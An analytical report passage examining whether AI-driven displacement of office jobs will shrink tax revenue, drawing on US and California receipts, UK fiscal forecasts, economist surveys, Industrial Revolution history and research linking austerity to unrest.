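The cause of weak hiring matters to a treasury mostly because it affects future tax revenue. If interest rates were the problem, hiring should recover. If companies moved the jobs abroad, the United States loses the tax revenue from those salaries, just as it would if they had automated the work. If AI is responsible, the effect should grow as the systems improve and more firms adopt them.

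### Total pay

Losing office jobs reduces the labour tax base only if wages from other jobs don't offset the loss. Since April 2023 the economy has lost 700,000 white-collar jobs and gained 4.4 million others. At constant pay rates, total wages would have fallen only if the average lost job paid more than six times as much as the average new one.

Tax revenue can fall even when total wages rise. If each lost job paid $100,000 and each new one pays $40,000, income and payroll tax together would still be about $18.5 billion a year higher, at 2026 rates for single workers. But if each lost job had paid $200,000, total wages would be $36 billion higher and the tax on them about $7 billion lower. Ramli's argument depends on the second case. That case doesn't match the studies, in which the people employers aren't hiring are mostly beginners.

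The loss is larger, but still modest, when measured against the old growth path. The Treasury's payroll tax receipts imply a US wage bill of roughly $12 trillion a year, and probably somewhat more, because wages above a ceiling are exempt from Social Security tax. If each of the 1.5 million missing jobs would have paid $60,000, the missing wages come to $90 billion, or less than 1 percent of the wage bill. Out of total revenue of about $5.4 trillion, the federal government would lose about $21 billion in tax if none of the people who would have held those jobs worked, and about $8 billion if they all earned $40,000 elsewhere.

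These figures leave out AI's effect on the pay of people who keep their jobs, and studies disagree about that effect. Edlich and Slok report a 6.7 percent decline in real wage growth in the most exposed occupations and put the loss at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers. That is about $4,800 per worker, far more than a 6.7 percent cut in a growth rate of 2 percent would produce, so the 6.7 percent must refer to something like the level of pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that employers have adjusted hiring rather than base pay. Davis, whose work the Forecasting Research Institute also reviews, finds that employment in highly exposed sectors has lagged since late 2022 but wages there have not fallen.

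Hiring fewer beginners can't explain the disagreement, because removing their low salaries should raise average pay. Edlich and Slok's result might reflect something specific to the low-paid jobs in their sample. The declines of 24.3 percent for service workers and 10.7 percent for the lowest-paid quarter of occupations seem very large to be the effect of a technology that many of those workers use little.

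Edlich and Slok find no significant effect on high earners' pay, and nothing in the other studies suggests one. On the evidence so far, AI has affected the pay of the people who contribute least to income-tax revenue. But the ADP figures cover only base pay, which excludes bonuses and shares. These can be a large part of what bankers and software engineers earn, so a bad bonus year would reduce income-tax revenue without appearing in the data.

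The labour share is too coarse a measure to settle this. In an economy of the size ITIF uses, one percentage point of it is about $280 billion. The $28 billion that Edlich and Slok attribute to AI would therefore lower it by 0.1 points, about as much as it has fallen in an average year anyway, and even the $90 billion of missing wages would lower it by only a third of a point. AI could already be moving that much income from workers to owners without anyone being able to see it in the national accounts.

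The damage could still grow. A graduate who isn't hired at 23 may not become a well-paid manager at 40, so most of the tax would be lost in the 2030s and 2040s. The payroll records don't yet cover enough years to show whether these graduates will reach well-paid jobs another way.

### What forecasters expect

According to a press article quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2026), most economists still saw little sign of disruption from AI but had begun to take seriously the possibility that it could come soon. The most thorough survey of their expectations, by Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and co-authors for the Forecasting Research Institute, ran from October 2025 to February 2026.

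Respondents spent an average of eight hours on the survey. They gave their best guesses for 2030 and 2050, then guessed again under three scenarios of AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the moderate one, it can do nearly all freelance programming jobs that would take a person five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely firms use it.

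On average, the economists gave a 39 percent probability to the slow scenario, 47 percent to the moderate one and 14 percent to the rapid one. The table shows their median forecasts.

| | 2025 | Best guess, 2030 | Best guess, 2050 | Rapid progress, 2030 | Rapid progress, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, percent a year | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| TFP growth, percent a year | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
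| Adults in the labour force, percent | 62.6 | 61.0 | 58.3 | 59.1 | 55.0 |
| White-collar share of the labour force, percent | 20.4 | 21 | 22 | 21 | 20 |

Even if AI progresses rapidly, the median economist expects unemployment of only about 6 percent. In that scenario, many more people leave the labour force, and the paper attributes roughly half of the decline in the labour force, or about 10 million jobs, to AI.

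The white-collar row understates the loss of office jobs because it shows a share of a shrinking labour force. In 2025, white-collar workers were 12.8 percent of all adults (20.4 percent of 62.6 percent). With rapid progress, they would be 11 percent by 2050, a relative fall of 14 percent. The superforecasters in the survey, who have a proven record of accurate predictions, expect white-collar workers to be 16 percent of the labour force in that case, which would reduce their share of all adults by almost a third. That would be a serious loss of office jobs, though it would be spread over 25 years.

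The survey's four main measures are GDP, total factor productivity, labour-force participation and the wealth of the richest tenth. They don't include total wages, but the growth forecasts still give some idea of step 2. With rapid progress, the economy in 2050 would be about 2.3 times its present size after inflation. Workers as a group would then earn less than they do now only if the labour share fell from ITIF's figure of 57 percent to below 25 percent.

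There is a lot of uncertainty around the medians. For the rapid scenario in 2050, the economists' typical 80 percent range is 1 to 7 percent for annual growth and, in the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, 45.5 to 61 percent for labour force participation. At 45.5 percent, tens of millions of people would be out of the labour force. Experts disagree more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about whether it will arrive, so faster progress in AI would not by itself bring them to agreement.

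The sample also has weaknesses. Only about 3 percent of the experts contacted completed the survey. Just 2 of the 69 economists came from the group of well-known economists such as Nobel laureates, although the institute calls the economists "leading" in its summary. Respondents were younger and more often European than the people invited, so the authors reweighted the economists' answers to correct for this.

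A forecast from the consultancy McKinsey gives reason to doubt Ramli's conclusion. In *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) expect about 11 million American workers (range 6 to 16 million) to need a new occupation over the next decade. More than 70 percent of the declining employment is in the lowest-paid two-fifths of jobs, such as office support and retail, while about 60 percent of the growing employment is in the best-paid two-fifths. If that happened, total wages would rise, and income-tax revenue would rise faster. But only one in seven of the displaced workers could move into a growing job with little or no retraining, so the well-paid vacancies might go to other people or stay empty.

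Scenarios such as the Anthropic Institute's produce far larger numbers. In another, from Indeed's Hiring Lab and reported by HR Dive, AI replaces tasks and unemployment reaches as much as 21.2 percent in the information sector and 11.8 percent in finance by 2032.

### How earlier forecasts have fared

It is too early to judge most predictions about AI and the economy. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within five years. The ADP study finds no economy-wide displacement in payroll data as of mid-2026, so most of the rise would have to come in the remaining time. That is possible if firms adopt AI very quickly.

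Forecasts of growth are even harder to check. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's review, the economist Daron Acemoglu expected AI to add about 0.07 percentage points a year to growth in total factor productivity (TFP), while Aghion and Bunel estimated 0.5 to 1.3 points. TFP growth varies so much from year to year that it may take several more years of data to reject even the higher estimates, and an effect as small as Acemoglu's might never be detectable.

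There is slightly more data to check the participation forecasts against, and they already look too optimistic. The median economist expected participation to fall from 62.6 percent in January 2025 to 61 percent by 2030. By February 2026 it had fallen to 62 percent, more than a third of the expected drop in about a fifth of the time. The CBO had projected roughly that level for 2050. This is weak evidence about AI, because a single month's figure can be misleading and ageing and lower immigration also reduce participation. But it suggests that the official baseline may overestimate how many workers the country will have.

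The survey's probabilities for AI progress are probably its most outdated figures. The survey closed in February 2026, and AI systems have improved very quickly since then, so the 14 percent probability of rapid progress is likely too low now. Raising it would lower the economists' overall forecast for jobs and raise their forecast for growth, which would have opposite effects on tax revenue.

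## What tax receipts show so far, and which countries are most exposed

US tax receipts show no collapse in wage income so far. Workers paid more tax in 2026 than in 2025. Corporate tax fell by about a quarter during a profit boom. That fits step 3 of the Bloomberg argument, but a change in tax law probably explains most of the fall.

### US federal receipts in 2026

The federal government collected a record $5.40 trillion in the fiscal year that ended on 30 September, 3 percent more than the year before (Burns, 2026, *US annual budget gap hits nearly $2 trillion, largest in 5 years*). The table breaks down receipts for the first eight months of that year, October to May, in billions of dollars, using figures from the Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review for May 2026* (2026).

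| | 2024–25 | 2025–26 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income and payroll tax withheld from pay | 2,403 | 2,506 | +4% |
| Other income and payroll tax, minus refunds | 586 | 631 | +8% |
| Corporate tax | 298 | 210 | −30% |
| Customs duties | 81 | 189 | +132% |
| Other | 113 | 119 | +5% |
| Total | 3,482 | 3,655 | +5% |

Employers send withheld taxes to the Treasury soon after each payday, so mass layoffs of well-paid staff would quickly reduce the withheld taxes in the first row. Those taxes rose by $103 billion, but more slowly than in fiscal 2025, when they grew by 6 percent. The Congressional Budget Office attributed that 6 percent growth to rising wages and salaries. Weak hiring and the income-tax cuts that Congress passed in 2025 may each explain part of the slowdown.

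Payroll tax is easier to interpret because its rates didn't change. It brought in 5 percent more over the same eight months, so total wages were probably growing at about that pace before adjusting for inflation. The figure is provisional because the Treasury initially estimates how withheld money splits between income and payroll tax, then corrects the split later.

Tax receipts can rule out a collapse in wages, but a modest loss could be too small to show up in them. On the previous section's estimate, the 1.5 million missing office jobs cost the government between $8 billion and $21 billion a year. Even the larger amount is less than 0.6 percent of the roughly $3.8 trillion that employers withhold each year. If the whole loss had happened in a single year, it would have reduced the growth of withheld taxes from nearly 5 percent to a little over 4 percent.

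### Corporate tax in a profit boom

Corporate tax receipts were down $86 billion, or 24 percent, over nine months, according to The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Nears $1.4 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). Companies' pre-tax earnings, however, had grown by $1.2 trillion, or 30 percent, in a year, according to Hindustan Times' *How the AI boom could worsen the rich world’s fiscal crunch* (2026).

Those percentages imply that annual earnings rose from about $4 trillion to $5.2 trillion, while nine months of corporate tax fell from about $358 billion to $272 billion. At an annual rate, corporate tax dropped from roughly 12 percent of earnings to 7 percent. The comparison is crude because companies can report earnings they don't yet owe tax on, such as a rise in the value of their stakes in other firms. The periods also don't match exactly, but the gap is too wide for that to explain.

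The most likely cause is the 2025 tax law, which lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment in the year they buy it. Suppose a company spends $100 million a year on equipment and used to spread each deduction evenly over five years. It deducted $100 million a year, made up of $20 million for each of the last five years' purchases. In the first year of the new rule, it deducts $100 million for new equipment and $80 million for the previous four years' purchases, or $180 million in total. If its spending stays the same, the total then falls by $20 million a year until it returns to $100 million in the fifth year.

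So part of the drop in corporate tax should reverse by itself. The rest will last as long as companies keep increasing their investment, as AI companies have been doing on an enormous scale. The 2026 figures are therefore a poor guide to how much tax AI profits will bring in once investment slows.

The government recovered some of the lost corporate tax through shareholders. Tax payments that people make themselves, instead of through an employer, rose by $75 billion, or 9 percent, in the eight months to May. These include tax on capital gains and dividends, but also tax from the self-employed. After refunds, the increase was $45 billion, about half of the loss in corporate tax.

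Total receipts show almost none of this, because tariffs distort them. Customs duties supplied three-fifths of the increase between October and May. Over the next four months, the government paid out more in tariff refunds than it collected in duties, because the Supreme Court had struck down a large part of President Trump's tariffs earlier in the year. Refunds came to $145 billion, according to Burns, and net tariff revenue ended the year 11 percent lower, at about $173 billion. Receipts other than tariffs grew by just under 4 percent. The refunds made growth in total receipts slow sharply over the summer, which could be mistaken for an effect of AI.

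### California's windfall from share prices

The effect of an AI boom on income tax is easier to see in California, because the state is home to many of the companies involved and taxes capital gains heavily. In January 2026, the state raised its income-tax forecast by $36.7 billion. Higher capital gains accounted for $21.2 billion of that and taxes withheld from pay for $13.3 billion. In May, the state added another $15.7 billion, largely because people had reported a spike in capital gains for 2025.

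The corporate tax forecast rose by $1.7 billion in January and fell by $1.6 billion in May, so nearly all the additional revenue came from individuals, many of them investors and employees with shares. The budget documents attribute the increase to the stock market and high-paying technology industries, but don't separate AI's effect from other influences on share prices.

Some of this windfall looks like tax on wages. Technology companies often pay staff partly in shares, and the shares' value counts as wages when employees receive them. By December 2025, such pay had accounted for a quarter of the growth in California's withheld taxes that fiscal year, according to *California Economy and Taxes* (2026), published by the state legislature's budget adviser, the Legislative Analyst's Office.

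Stock pay can hide the effect of job losses on tax receipts. Suppose a company has 100 engineers, each of whom receives a $200,000 salary and $100,000 in shares. It dismisses 20 of them, and its share price rises by 75 percent. Each of the other 80 receives the same number of shares as before, now worth $175,000, so total taxable pay is still $30 million. If the share price later falls back to its original level, taxable pay drops to $24 million, and the job losses reduce tax receipts years after they happened.

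Capital gains are also a weak replacement for wages as a source of tax because a salary is taxable every year, while a rise in a share price is taxable only once. If a share goes from $100 to $200, its owner eventually pays tax on the $100 gain, but the share produces no more capital gains tax unless its price rises again. A government that replaced lost wage tax with capital gains tax would need share prices to keep rising, though it would also collect tax on any dividends.

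California's Legislative Analyst's Office warned in *The 2026-27 Budget* (2025) that it was "not safe to bet" on the enthusiasm for AI lasting. Income-tax collections were then growing at double-digit rates, even though high borrowing costs and new tariffs were holding back the wider economy. The office estimated a deficit of $18 billion in November, but in January the governor expected about $3 billion, mainly because his forecast did not allow for the strong risk of a fall in the stock market (Legislative Analyst's Office, 2026).

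California has lost a windfall before, going from a record surplus of $97.5 billion in 2022 to an estimated deficit of $56 billion over the next two fiscal years, according to CalMatters (2025). The 1990s internet boom raised annual federal revenue by 2.2 percent of GDP, and those gains eroded more slowly, within a decade, according to earlier Brookings research reported by Fortune (2026).

A fall in AI share prices would differ from the event Ramli describes. If investors decided that AI was less useful than they had hoped, California would lose its windfall, but many office workers would keep their jobs. The state would be in real trouble if share prices fell while AI went on replacing people, as in Citrini's scenario, or if AI became so cheap that its makers earned little from it.

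### The United Kingdom's frozen thresholds

Frozen tax thresholds can also make British tax totals misleading. In most of the UK, people pay 20 percent income tax on earnings between £12,570 and £50,270 and 40 percent on the next band, and the government has frozen both thresholds. Somebody who earns £50,000 pays £7,486. After a 5 percent raise to £52,500, they pay £8,432, almost 13 percent more. If prices have also risen by 5 percent, they are no richer. But if everyone on this salary got the same raise, 11 out of every 100 could lose their jobs and the group would still pay as much income tax in cash terms as before.

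In November 2025, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the UK's fiscal watchdog, forecast that taxes would reach a record 38.3 percent of GDP by 2030–31. About two-thirds of the increase came from personal taxes, mainly because of frozen tax thresholds and higher employer contributions, according to Resultsense (2025). When the OBR raised its tax forecast in March 2026, share prices accounted for around two-thirds of the change, according to Why Media (2026). British revenue could therefore keep rising for several years even while AI reduced the number of well-paid jobs.

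The Office for Budget Responsibility's *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026) considers the longer run. Its baseline keeps wages and salaries at 40 percent of GDP and taxes at about 38 percent. In an alternative scenario, AI halves the wage share to 20 percent of GDP by 2075–76, and profits rise by the same amount. The OBR puts the average effective tax rate at 46 percent on wages and 27 percent on profits, so this shift would reduce revenue by 3.8 percent of GDP a year, taking taxes below 35 percent of GDP.

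That is a tenth of all tax revenue, but it takes 45 years to build up, and a wage share that low is near the extreme of what economists have modelled. The UK's labour share, which is higher than the wage share because it also includes employers' social contributions and self-employment income, has stayed at around 55 percent since the mid-1980s, while computers and the internet spread. The OBR estimates that over the next ten years AI could replace about 10 percent of the workforce and make another 30 percent more productive.

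The scenario also leaves GDP unchanged, so AI takes over much of the work without making the country any richer. If extra growth of about 0.23 percentage points a year made GDP 11 percent larger than in the baseline by 2075–76, the government would collect as much money as before. The OBR's central estimate for AI's effect on productivity is similar, at 0.2 points a year, but it covers only the next decade. As in ITIF's model, collecting the same amount doesn't help much if pension and health care costs grow with the economy.

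For each point of GDP that moves from wages to profits, the UK would lose 0.19 percent of GDP in tax, compared with 0.11 percent of national income at the illustrative US rates. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the US rates cover only federal taxes and the OBR's definition of wages excludes employers' contributions. Still, the UK would probably lose more from such a shift than the US, even though the US federal government relies more heavily on taxes on labour. The size of the loss depends on the gap between the tax rates on wages and profits.

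### Whether consumption taxes protect a country

A country that raises much of its revenue from VAT is safer at first. Suppose total wages fall by a tenth, nobody in the country receives the lost wages as profit, and all personal income tax comes from wages. The average OECD country would then directly lose 4.9 percent of its tax revenue, and the United States, counting all levels of government, would lose 6.4 percent.

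But people who earn less also spend less. If wages pay for two-thirds of consumer spending and households cut spending by the full amount of their lost pay, consumption-tax revenue falls by 6.7 percent. The average OECD country then loses another 2.1 percent of its revenue and the United States another 1.1 percent. This brings their total losses to 7.0 and 7.5 percent, respectively, and removes most of the advantage of VAT countries. Savings and unemployment benefits would soften the fall in spending, so VAT countries would keep some of their advantage in the first years.

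The difference is larger at the extremes. Germany raises about two-thirds of its tax revenue from personal income tax and social contributions, while Chile raises less than a fifth from them and about half from consumption taxes. On the same assumptions, Germany would lose around 8 percent of its revenue and Chile around 5 percent. Germany has also promised its citizens more than Chile has, and would have to keep paying for pensions and health insurance that today's workers finance through their contributions.

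### When the profits are abroad

These calculations depend on where the lost wages go. In this example, a British accounting firm replaces 100 employees earning £40,000 each with an AI service that costs £3 million a year. The service costs its maker £0.5 million to run. The table uses the OBR's average tax rates and shows amounts in millions of pounds. It assumes a foreign supplier books all its profit outside the UK.

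| | Before | AI from a British company | AI from a foreign company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages of the 100 employees | 4.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accounting firm's additional profit | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| AI company's profit in the UK | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| UK tax on all of these | 1.84 | 0.95 | 0.27 |

The government loses about half of the tax if the AI company is British and 85 percent if it is foreign. VAT doesn't make up the loss, because the accounting firm can reclaim the VAT it pays on the service. Raising the tax rate on profits would help much less if the company is foreign, since only £1 million is left in the country to tax.

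A foreign AI company may owe no British tax on its profit if it sells from abroad and has no taxable presence in the UK. If it has a British subsidiary, the subsidiary can pay a sister company in a low-tax country for the right to use the AI model, which moves most of the profit there. The largest digital multinationals already pay tax at rates well below the OECD average of 20.2 percent, according to the Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI*. American companies can also shift profit out of the US this way, and Price and Suresh suggest that stopping them from moving intellectual property to foreign subsidiaries could reduce the damage to US federal revenue.

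The OBR's long-run scenario assumes that existing British taxes apply to all the additional profit, and the OBR lists gains that build up offshore as a separate risk. If companies booked half of the new profits abroad, the UK would lose a further 2.7 percent of GDP a year, bringing the total loss to 6.5 percent.

### The Windfall Trust's average country

*When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*, a 2026 Windfall Trust paper by Ieong, Saputra and colleagues, simulates six ten-year scenarios for an "average OECD country" without a large AI industry. Cumulative tax revenue is roughly flat in the most favourable scenario and falls by 15 percent in the least favourable. That fall grows to as much as 28 percent once the government's support for displaced workers is subtracted.

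Even the mild case assumes that AI displaces 12 percent of workers, such as translators, paralegals and junior software developers, according to the Financial Times' *Generating tax revenues in an automated world*. Revenue holds up in this case because domestic companies and consumers keep most of the gains. Deric Cheng, a co-author of the paper, told the newspaper that the result was "a little less disruptive than we might have expected".

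Tax losses grow when workers' former pay becomes foreign profits or untaxed savings from lower prices. Ieong and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that the profits go abroad, given where the leading AI companies are. That assumption fits most OECD members, but it makes results for an average country a poor guide to the United States.

A cumulative figure also understates the loss in the final years. If the shortfall grew by the same amount each year, a 15 percent loss over the decade would mean a loss of about 27 percent in the tenth year. The OBR's scenario takes 45 years to reach a loss of 10 percent. It changes only the wage share and keeps all the profits taxable at home, so most of the difference between the two results comes from how fast jobs disappear and who receives the money.

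Ieong and colleagues say their results are not predictions, and they offer a simulator that lets readers change the assumptions. Their figures are most useful for comparing scenarios. Support for displaced workers adds as much as 13 points to the worst result, nearly as much as the lost tax, even though they describe their spending assumptions as relatively modest. For a country in that position, step 4 of the Bloomberg argument would matter almost as much as steps 2 and 3 combined.

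Germany looks more exposed than most, because it taxes wages heavily and buys much of its AI from American companies. The United States also taxes labour heavily, but it can tax the AI companies' profits if it chooses to. Ireland's exposure is harder to judge, because foreign multinationals book large profits there and pay a big share of its corporate tax. It could collect tax on AI profits earned in the rest of Europe while its own office workers lost their jobs. That revenue would depend on where a few companies chose to keep their intellectual property, and they could move it much faster than Ireland could replace the lost tax.

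## Historical evidence on machines, tax revenue and unrest

According to Российская газета, the Bloomberg feature compares AI to the Industrial Revolution. It reportedly says that machines pushed peasants off the land, governments came to rely on taxing wages, and industrialisation brought political upheaval instead of prosperity in several countries. Most of this happened in some form, but not in that order. Britain's long period of poor wage growth ended around 1840, a century before most British workers paid income tax, so it isn't evidence of what happens when a state loses that revenue.

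The claim about peasants is also doubtful. Allen (2009) argues in *Engels' pause* that enclosure, in which Parliament let landowners take over common fields, did not drive British workers from the land. Poor relief paid men to stay in the countryside. By 1801 only 36 percent of the workforce was in farming, too few to supply the factories with endless cheap labour.

### When governments began to tax wages

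Before they had income taxes, both the British and the US governments lived mostly on taxes on goods.

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Main sources of revenue before income tax | Customs duties, taxes on goods such as beer and tea, land tax | Tariffs, later also taxes on alcohol and tobacco |
| First income tax | 1799, for the war with France | 1861–62, for the Civil War |
| Income tax in force ever since | 1842 | 1913 |
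| First national payroll tax on ordinary workers | 1912 | 1937 |
| Income tax reaches most wage earners | Second World War | Second World War |

Income tax fell on the well-off for most of its history. Britain had none between 1816 and 1842, and the 1842 tax applied only to incomes above £150 a year. *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) puts a handloom weaver's pay in 1830 at 75 old pence a week, or about £16 a year. When power looms destroyed this trade, the Treasury lost no income tax, only what the weavers had been paying in taxes on things like beer, tea and sugar. Local property taxes, not the Treasury, paid for poor relief.

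In the United States, the number of people who paid income tax rose from about 4 million in 1939 to more than 40 million in 1945. American employers began withholding the tax from wages in 1943, and Britain introduced its present withholding system in 1944.

The comparison is partly right. Modern governments depend on taxing wages partly because industrialisation put millions of people on the payrolls of large employers, which made wages easy to tax. But wars did more than factories to make governments tax them. The history is also some evidence against step 5 of the Bloomberg argument, that governments won't adapt, because the United States replaced tariffs with income tax as its main source of revenue within about 30 years. However, wages were growing at the time, and part of the change happened during world wars, when voters accept taxes they would otherwise reject. Neither country has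 ever had machines replace the people who pay most of its income tax.

### Engels' pause

The feature also refers to "Engels' pause", according to InternetUA's Ukrainian summary, *МВФ назвав несподівану загрозу штучного інтелекту для економіки* (2026). In the same summary, Anders Borg says that AI could increase productivity enormously and, like the Industrial Revolution, cause rapid political change.

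Allen named the pause after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in the 1840s. By Allen's figures, British output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage rose by only 12 percent. The labour share fell from about 60 percent of national income to about half, and the share going to profits doubled. Between 1840 and 1900, by contrast, output per worker grew by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent.

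Allen explains both halves with one model. New machines made capital more valuable, so profits rose. Owners saved and invested much of those profits, but at first there was too little capital for the new technology to raise wages. By the middle of the century enough capital had accumulated for wages to grow along with productivity. Other historians emphasize bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and the Corn Laws, which kept food expensive until 1846. Allen thinks these may have been incidental, since his model reproduces the pause without them.

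Crafts challenges the size of the pause and, more importantly for tax, the fall in the labour share. With newer data, output per worker rose by 44 percent between 1770 and 1840, and what workers could buy with their wages rose by 27 percent. That is still a large gap. But the labour share depends on a different measure of wages:

$$\text{labour share in 1840} = \text{labour share in 1770} \times \frac{\text{growth factor of wages}}{\text{growth factor of output per worker}}$$

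This works only if wages and output are adjusted for inflation with the same prices. Allen adjusted wages by the cost of living, which included a lot of food, and output by the prices of British output, which included many manufactured goods that were getting cheaper. If wages are also adjusted by output prices, they grew by 39.8 percent, almost as fast as output per worker. The labour share then falls from 61 percent to 61 × 1.398 / 1.439, or about 59 percent. With the cost-of-living measure, the same formula gives 54 percent.

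Allen had partly anticipated this objection with a separate calculation in current prices, which needs no adjustment for inflation. It also showed the labour share falling, from 50 percent in 1801 to 45 percent in 1841, but it relied on older estimates of national income. Crafts also cites later work in which Allen used contemporary estimates of how much each social class earned and found a labour share of 56.6 percent in both 1798 and 1846. The fall was therefore probably small. In Crafts's figures, the share going to profits rose a lot, but at the expense of landowners, whose share fell from 22 percent in 1770 to 8.5 percent in 1860.

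Revenue from a tax on wages, as a percentage of GDP, follows the labour share, which hardly changed on Crafts's figures. But what workers could buy with their pay rose only 14 percent in the 60 years to 1830, so they had good reason to be angry even though a modern tax system would have had no revenue problem.

This holds even on Allen's figures. Allen finds no growth in the average real wage in the worst decades, from 1800 to 1830, but the workforce grew by about 1.3 percent a year, so total wages still rose by almost half. If Britain had taxed labour at 26 percent and capital at 15 percent, the illustrative rates used earlier, and the labour share had fallen from 60 to 50 percent, it would still have collected about 39 percent more real revenue per worker in 1840 than in 1780. Engels' pause illustrates step 1 for some trades, but not step 2, a fall in total wages.

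It was a disaster for those trades. The number of handloom weavers in Britain fell from 240,000 in 1820 to 43,000 in 1850. Their weekly pay rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805, partly because machines had made yarn cheap, but fell back to 75 pence by 1830. Over roughly the same period, the number of lower-middle-class families grew from 253,000 to 649,000, so better jobs did appear, though not necessarily for weavers.

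Crafts concludes that the early Industrial Revolution was too slow to be an example of rapid labour-saving technology that seriously reduced the labour share. Steam engines added only about 0.02 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 1800 and 1830, and had their greatest effect almost a century after James Watt's patent. The period is therefore poor evidence for either Ramli's warning or reassurance about AI, since it doesn't show how an economy copes with fast displacement.

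Allen's explanation for the recovery, that wages eventually rose because the new machinery needed people to work with it, might not apply to AI either. If AI could do most of that work as well, more investment might not bring the same recovery in wages. But the old pattern could repeat much faster if AI left plenty of work that only people could do.

### Robots, computers and tax revenue in Europe

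In *Automation and taxation* (2024), Hötte, Theodorakopoulos and Koutroumpis tested whether tax revenue changed differently in countries where automation grew faster, using data on 19 European countries from 1995 to 2016. They measured automation by industrial robots per hour worked, and by the stock of computers, communications equipment and software per hour worked. They allowed for lasting differences between countries, shocks that hit every country in the same year, and factors such as public debt.

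The table shows what they found for each type of tax. "Down" means that more automation went with less revenue.

| | Robots, 1995–2007 | Robots, 2008–2016 | Information technology, whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | Down | No clear link | Slightly down |
| Payroll tax (social contributions) | No clear link | No clear link | No clear link |
| Taxes on income, profits and property | Down | No clear link | No clear link |
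| Taxes on goods and services | Larger share of revenue | No clear link | Slightly down |

The study misleadingly calls the third row "capital" taxes. An appendix to the 2022 version of the paper shows that the category contains all income tax, including tax on wages. The data can't separate tax on wages from tax on capital, so the fall before 2008 could be a fall in the revenue that worries Ramli.

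Before 2008, an increase in robots of one standard deviation (a typical-sized difference within the sample) was associated with about 7 percent less total revenue. The article's text gives the figure as 0.07 percent, but its estimate of −0.069 is for the logarithm of revenue, which corresponds to about 7 percent.

Even this calculation leaves out the main way automation could reduce revenue, because it holds total wages and capital income constant. Hötte and colleagues examine those separately and find that, before 2008, the same increase in robots was associated with about 24 percent lower total wages and 18 percent lower capital income. These figures are too large to be a believable effect of machines used mainly in factories, and may partly reflect other differences between countries. Germany, for example, installed many robots in those years while its unions accepted very small pay rises,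 and several poorer countries in the sample had few robots and fast-growing wages. Hötte and colleagues themselves treat their results as associations, not proof of cause.

Information technology had a different pattern. Before 2008 it was associated with fewer jobs but higher wages, and total wages showed no clear change. This matches the earlier example of a company that eliminates a job and gives the savings to the remaining staff, which is one of the safer outcomes for a treasury. After 2007 the link with job losses disappeared, while capital income rose.

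From this, Hötte and colleagues conclude that automation may reduce revenue in its early years but that new jobs later make up for the loss, so worries about public budgets are short-sighted. Their data support this only weakly. The later period is short and includes the financial crisis, which could hide an effect. The results also depend on the method. In the 2022 version, the negative link between information technology and total revenue over the whole period was twice as strong and statistically much more certain.

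I would be wrong to read this as showing that AI won't erode the tax base.

Industrial robots do a narrow range of manual tasks, and the computers of that period mostly helped office workers instead of replacing them. Both left plenty of other work for people to move into. The study is better evidence for the effects of AI that assists workers than of AI that takes over whole jobs.

### Spending cuts and unrest

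Step 5 depends less on the technology than on how people react when a government runs short of money, so older evidence is more useful here. In *Austerity and anarchy* (2020), Ponticelli and Voth compared budgets and unrest in 24 European countries from 1919 to 2008. They counted general strikes, riots, anti-government demonstrations, political assassinations and attempted revolutions reported in the New York Times.

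In years when government spending rose, countries had fewer than 1.4 such incidents on average. Moderate cuts made no difference. When governments cut spending by more than 3 percent of GDP, the average was 2.7 incidents, and when they cut it by 5 percent or more, the average was about 4. Increases in tax revenue had small and statistically insignificant effects.

Recessions could cause both cuts and protests, so Ponticelli and Voth also looked at cuts that governments seemed to have copied from their neighbours. The link remained, but its direction is much more certain than its size. A cut of 2.5 percent of GDP went with 0.16 additional incidents per 10 million people in the simpler calculation and 1.7 in this one.

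The difference between cuts and taxes matters most for Ramli's argument. If income-tax revenue falls, the risk of unrest comes from the government responding with cuts to pensions, benefits or public jobs, and it may be able to avoid much of that risk by raising other taxes. Taxes can also provoke unrest, as Britain's poll-tax riots of 1990 and France's yellow-vest protests of 2018 showed, but on average they have led to less of it than cuts have.

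Ramli's warning that AI could bring down governments can mean several things. The mildest is that a party loses power, which happens often in democracies. Ponticelli and Voth cite research by Alesina and colleagues showing that governments typically don't lose votes after cutting spending. This qualifies their own result, since a policy can cause protests without costing a government the next election. They also cite Paldam's study of South America in the 1980s, which found that unrest rose before governments introduced cuts and fell once the cuts took effect.

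Unrest is more serious, but in these data it was mostly demonstrations, riots and strikes. France and Italy both had unrest of this kind in the mid-1990s and changed little afterwards. In late 1995, French public-sector workers went on strike against Prime Minister Alain Juppé's plan to cut the deficit. He gave up part of the plan, and his side lost the parliamentary election two years later. Italians protested against pension cuts in late 1994, and Silvio Berlusconi's government fell that December after a coalition partner left.

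The collapse of a political system is much rarer. The data contain about one attempted revolution per country every 18 years, and most attempts fail. Germany had five in 1923 alone, but the Weimar Republic survived for another decade before falling during the Great Depression, after severe spending cuts and mass unemployment. So the outcome Ramli fears has happened in a modern industrial country, though the German state kept collecting taxes under the Nazis.

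How likely AI is to cause cuts large enough to provoke unrest depends on how fast revenue falls. In the Windfall Trust's worst scenario, revenue in the tenth year would be about 27 percent below its starting point if the loss grew steadily. For a country that collects a third of GDP in tax, that is a loss of 9 percent of GDP, or 0.9 percent of GDP a year. Annual cuts of that size are well below the level at which Ponticelli and Voth find more unrest. But they link unrest only to cuts in the same year, and ten years of cuts might wear down people's patience in a way their method would miss.

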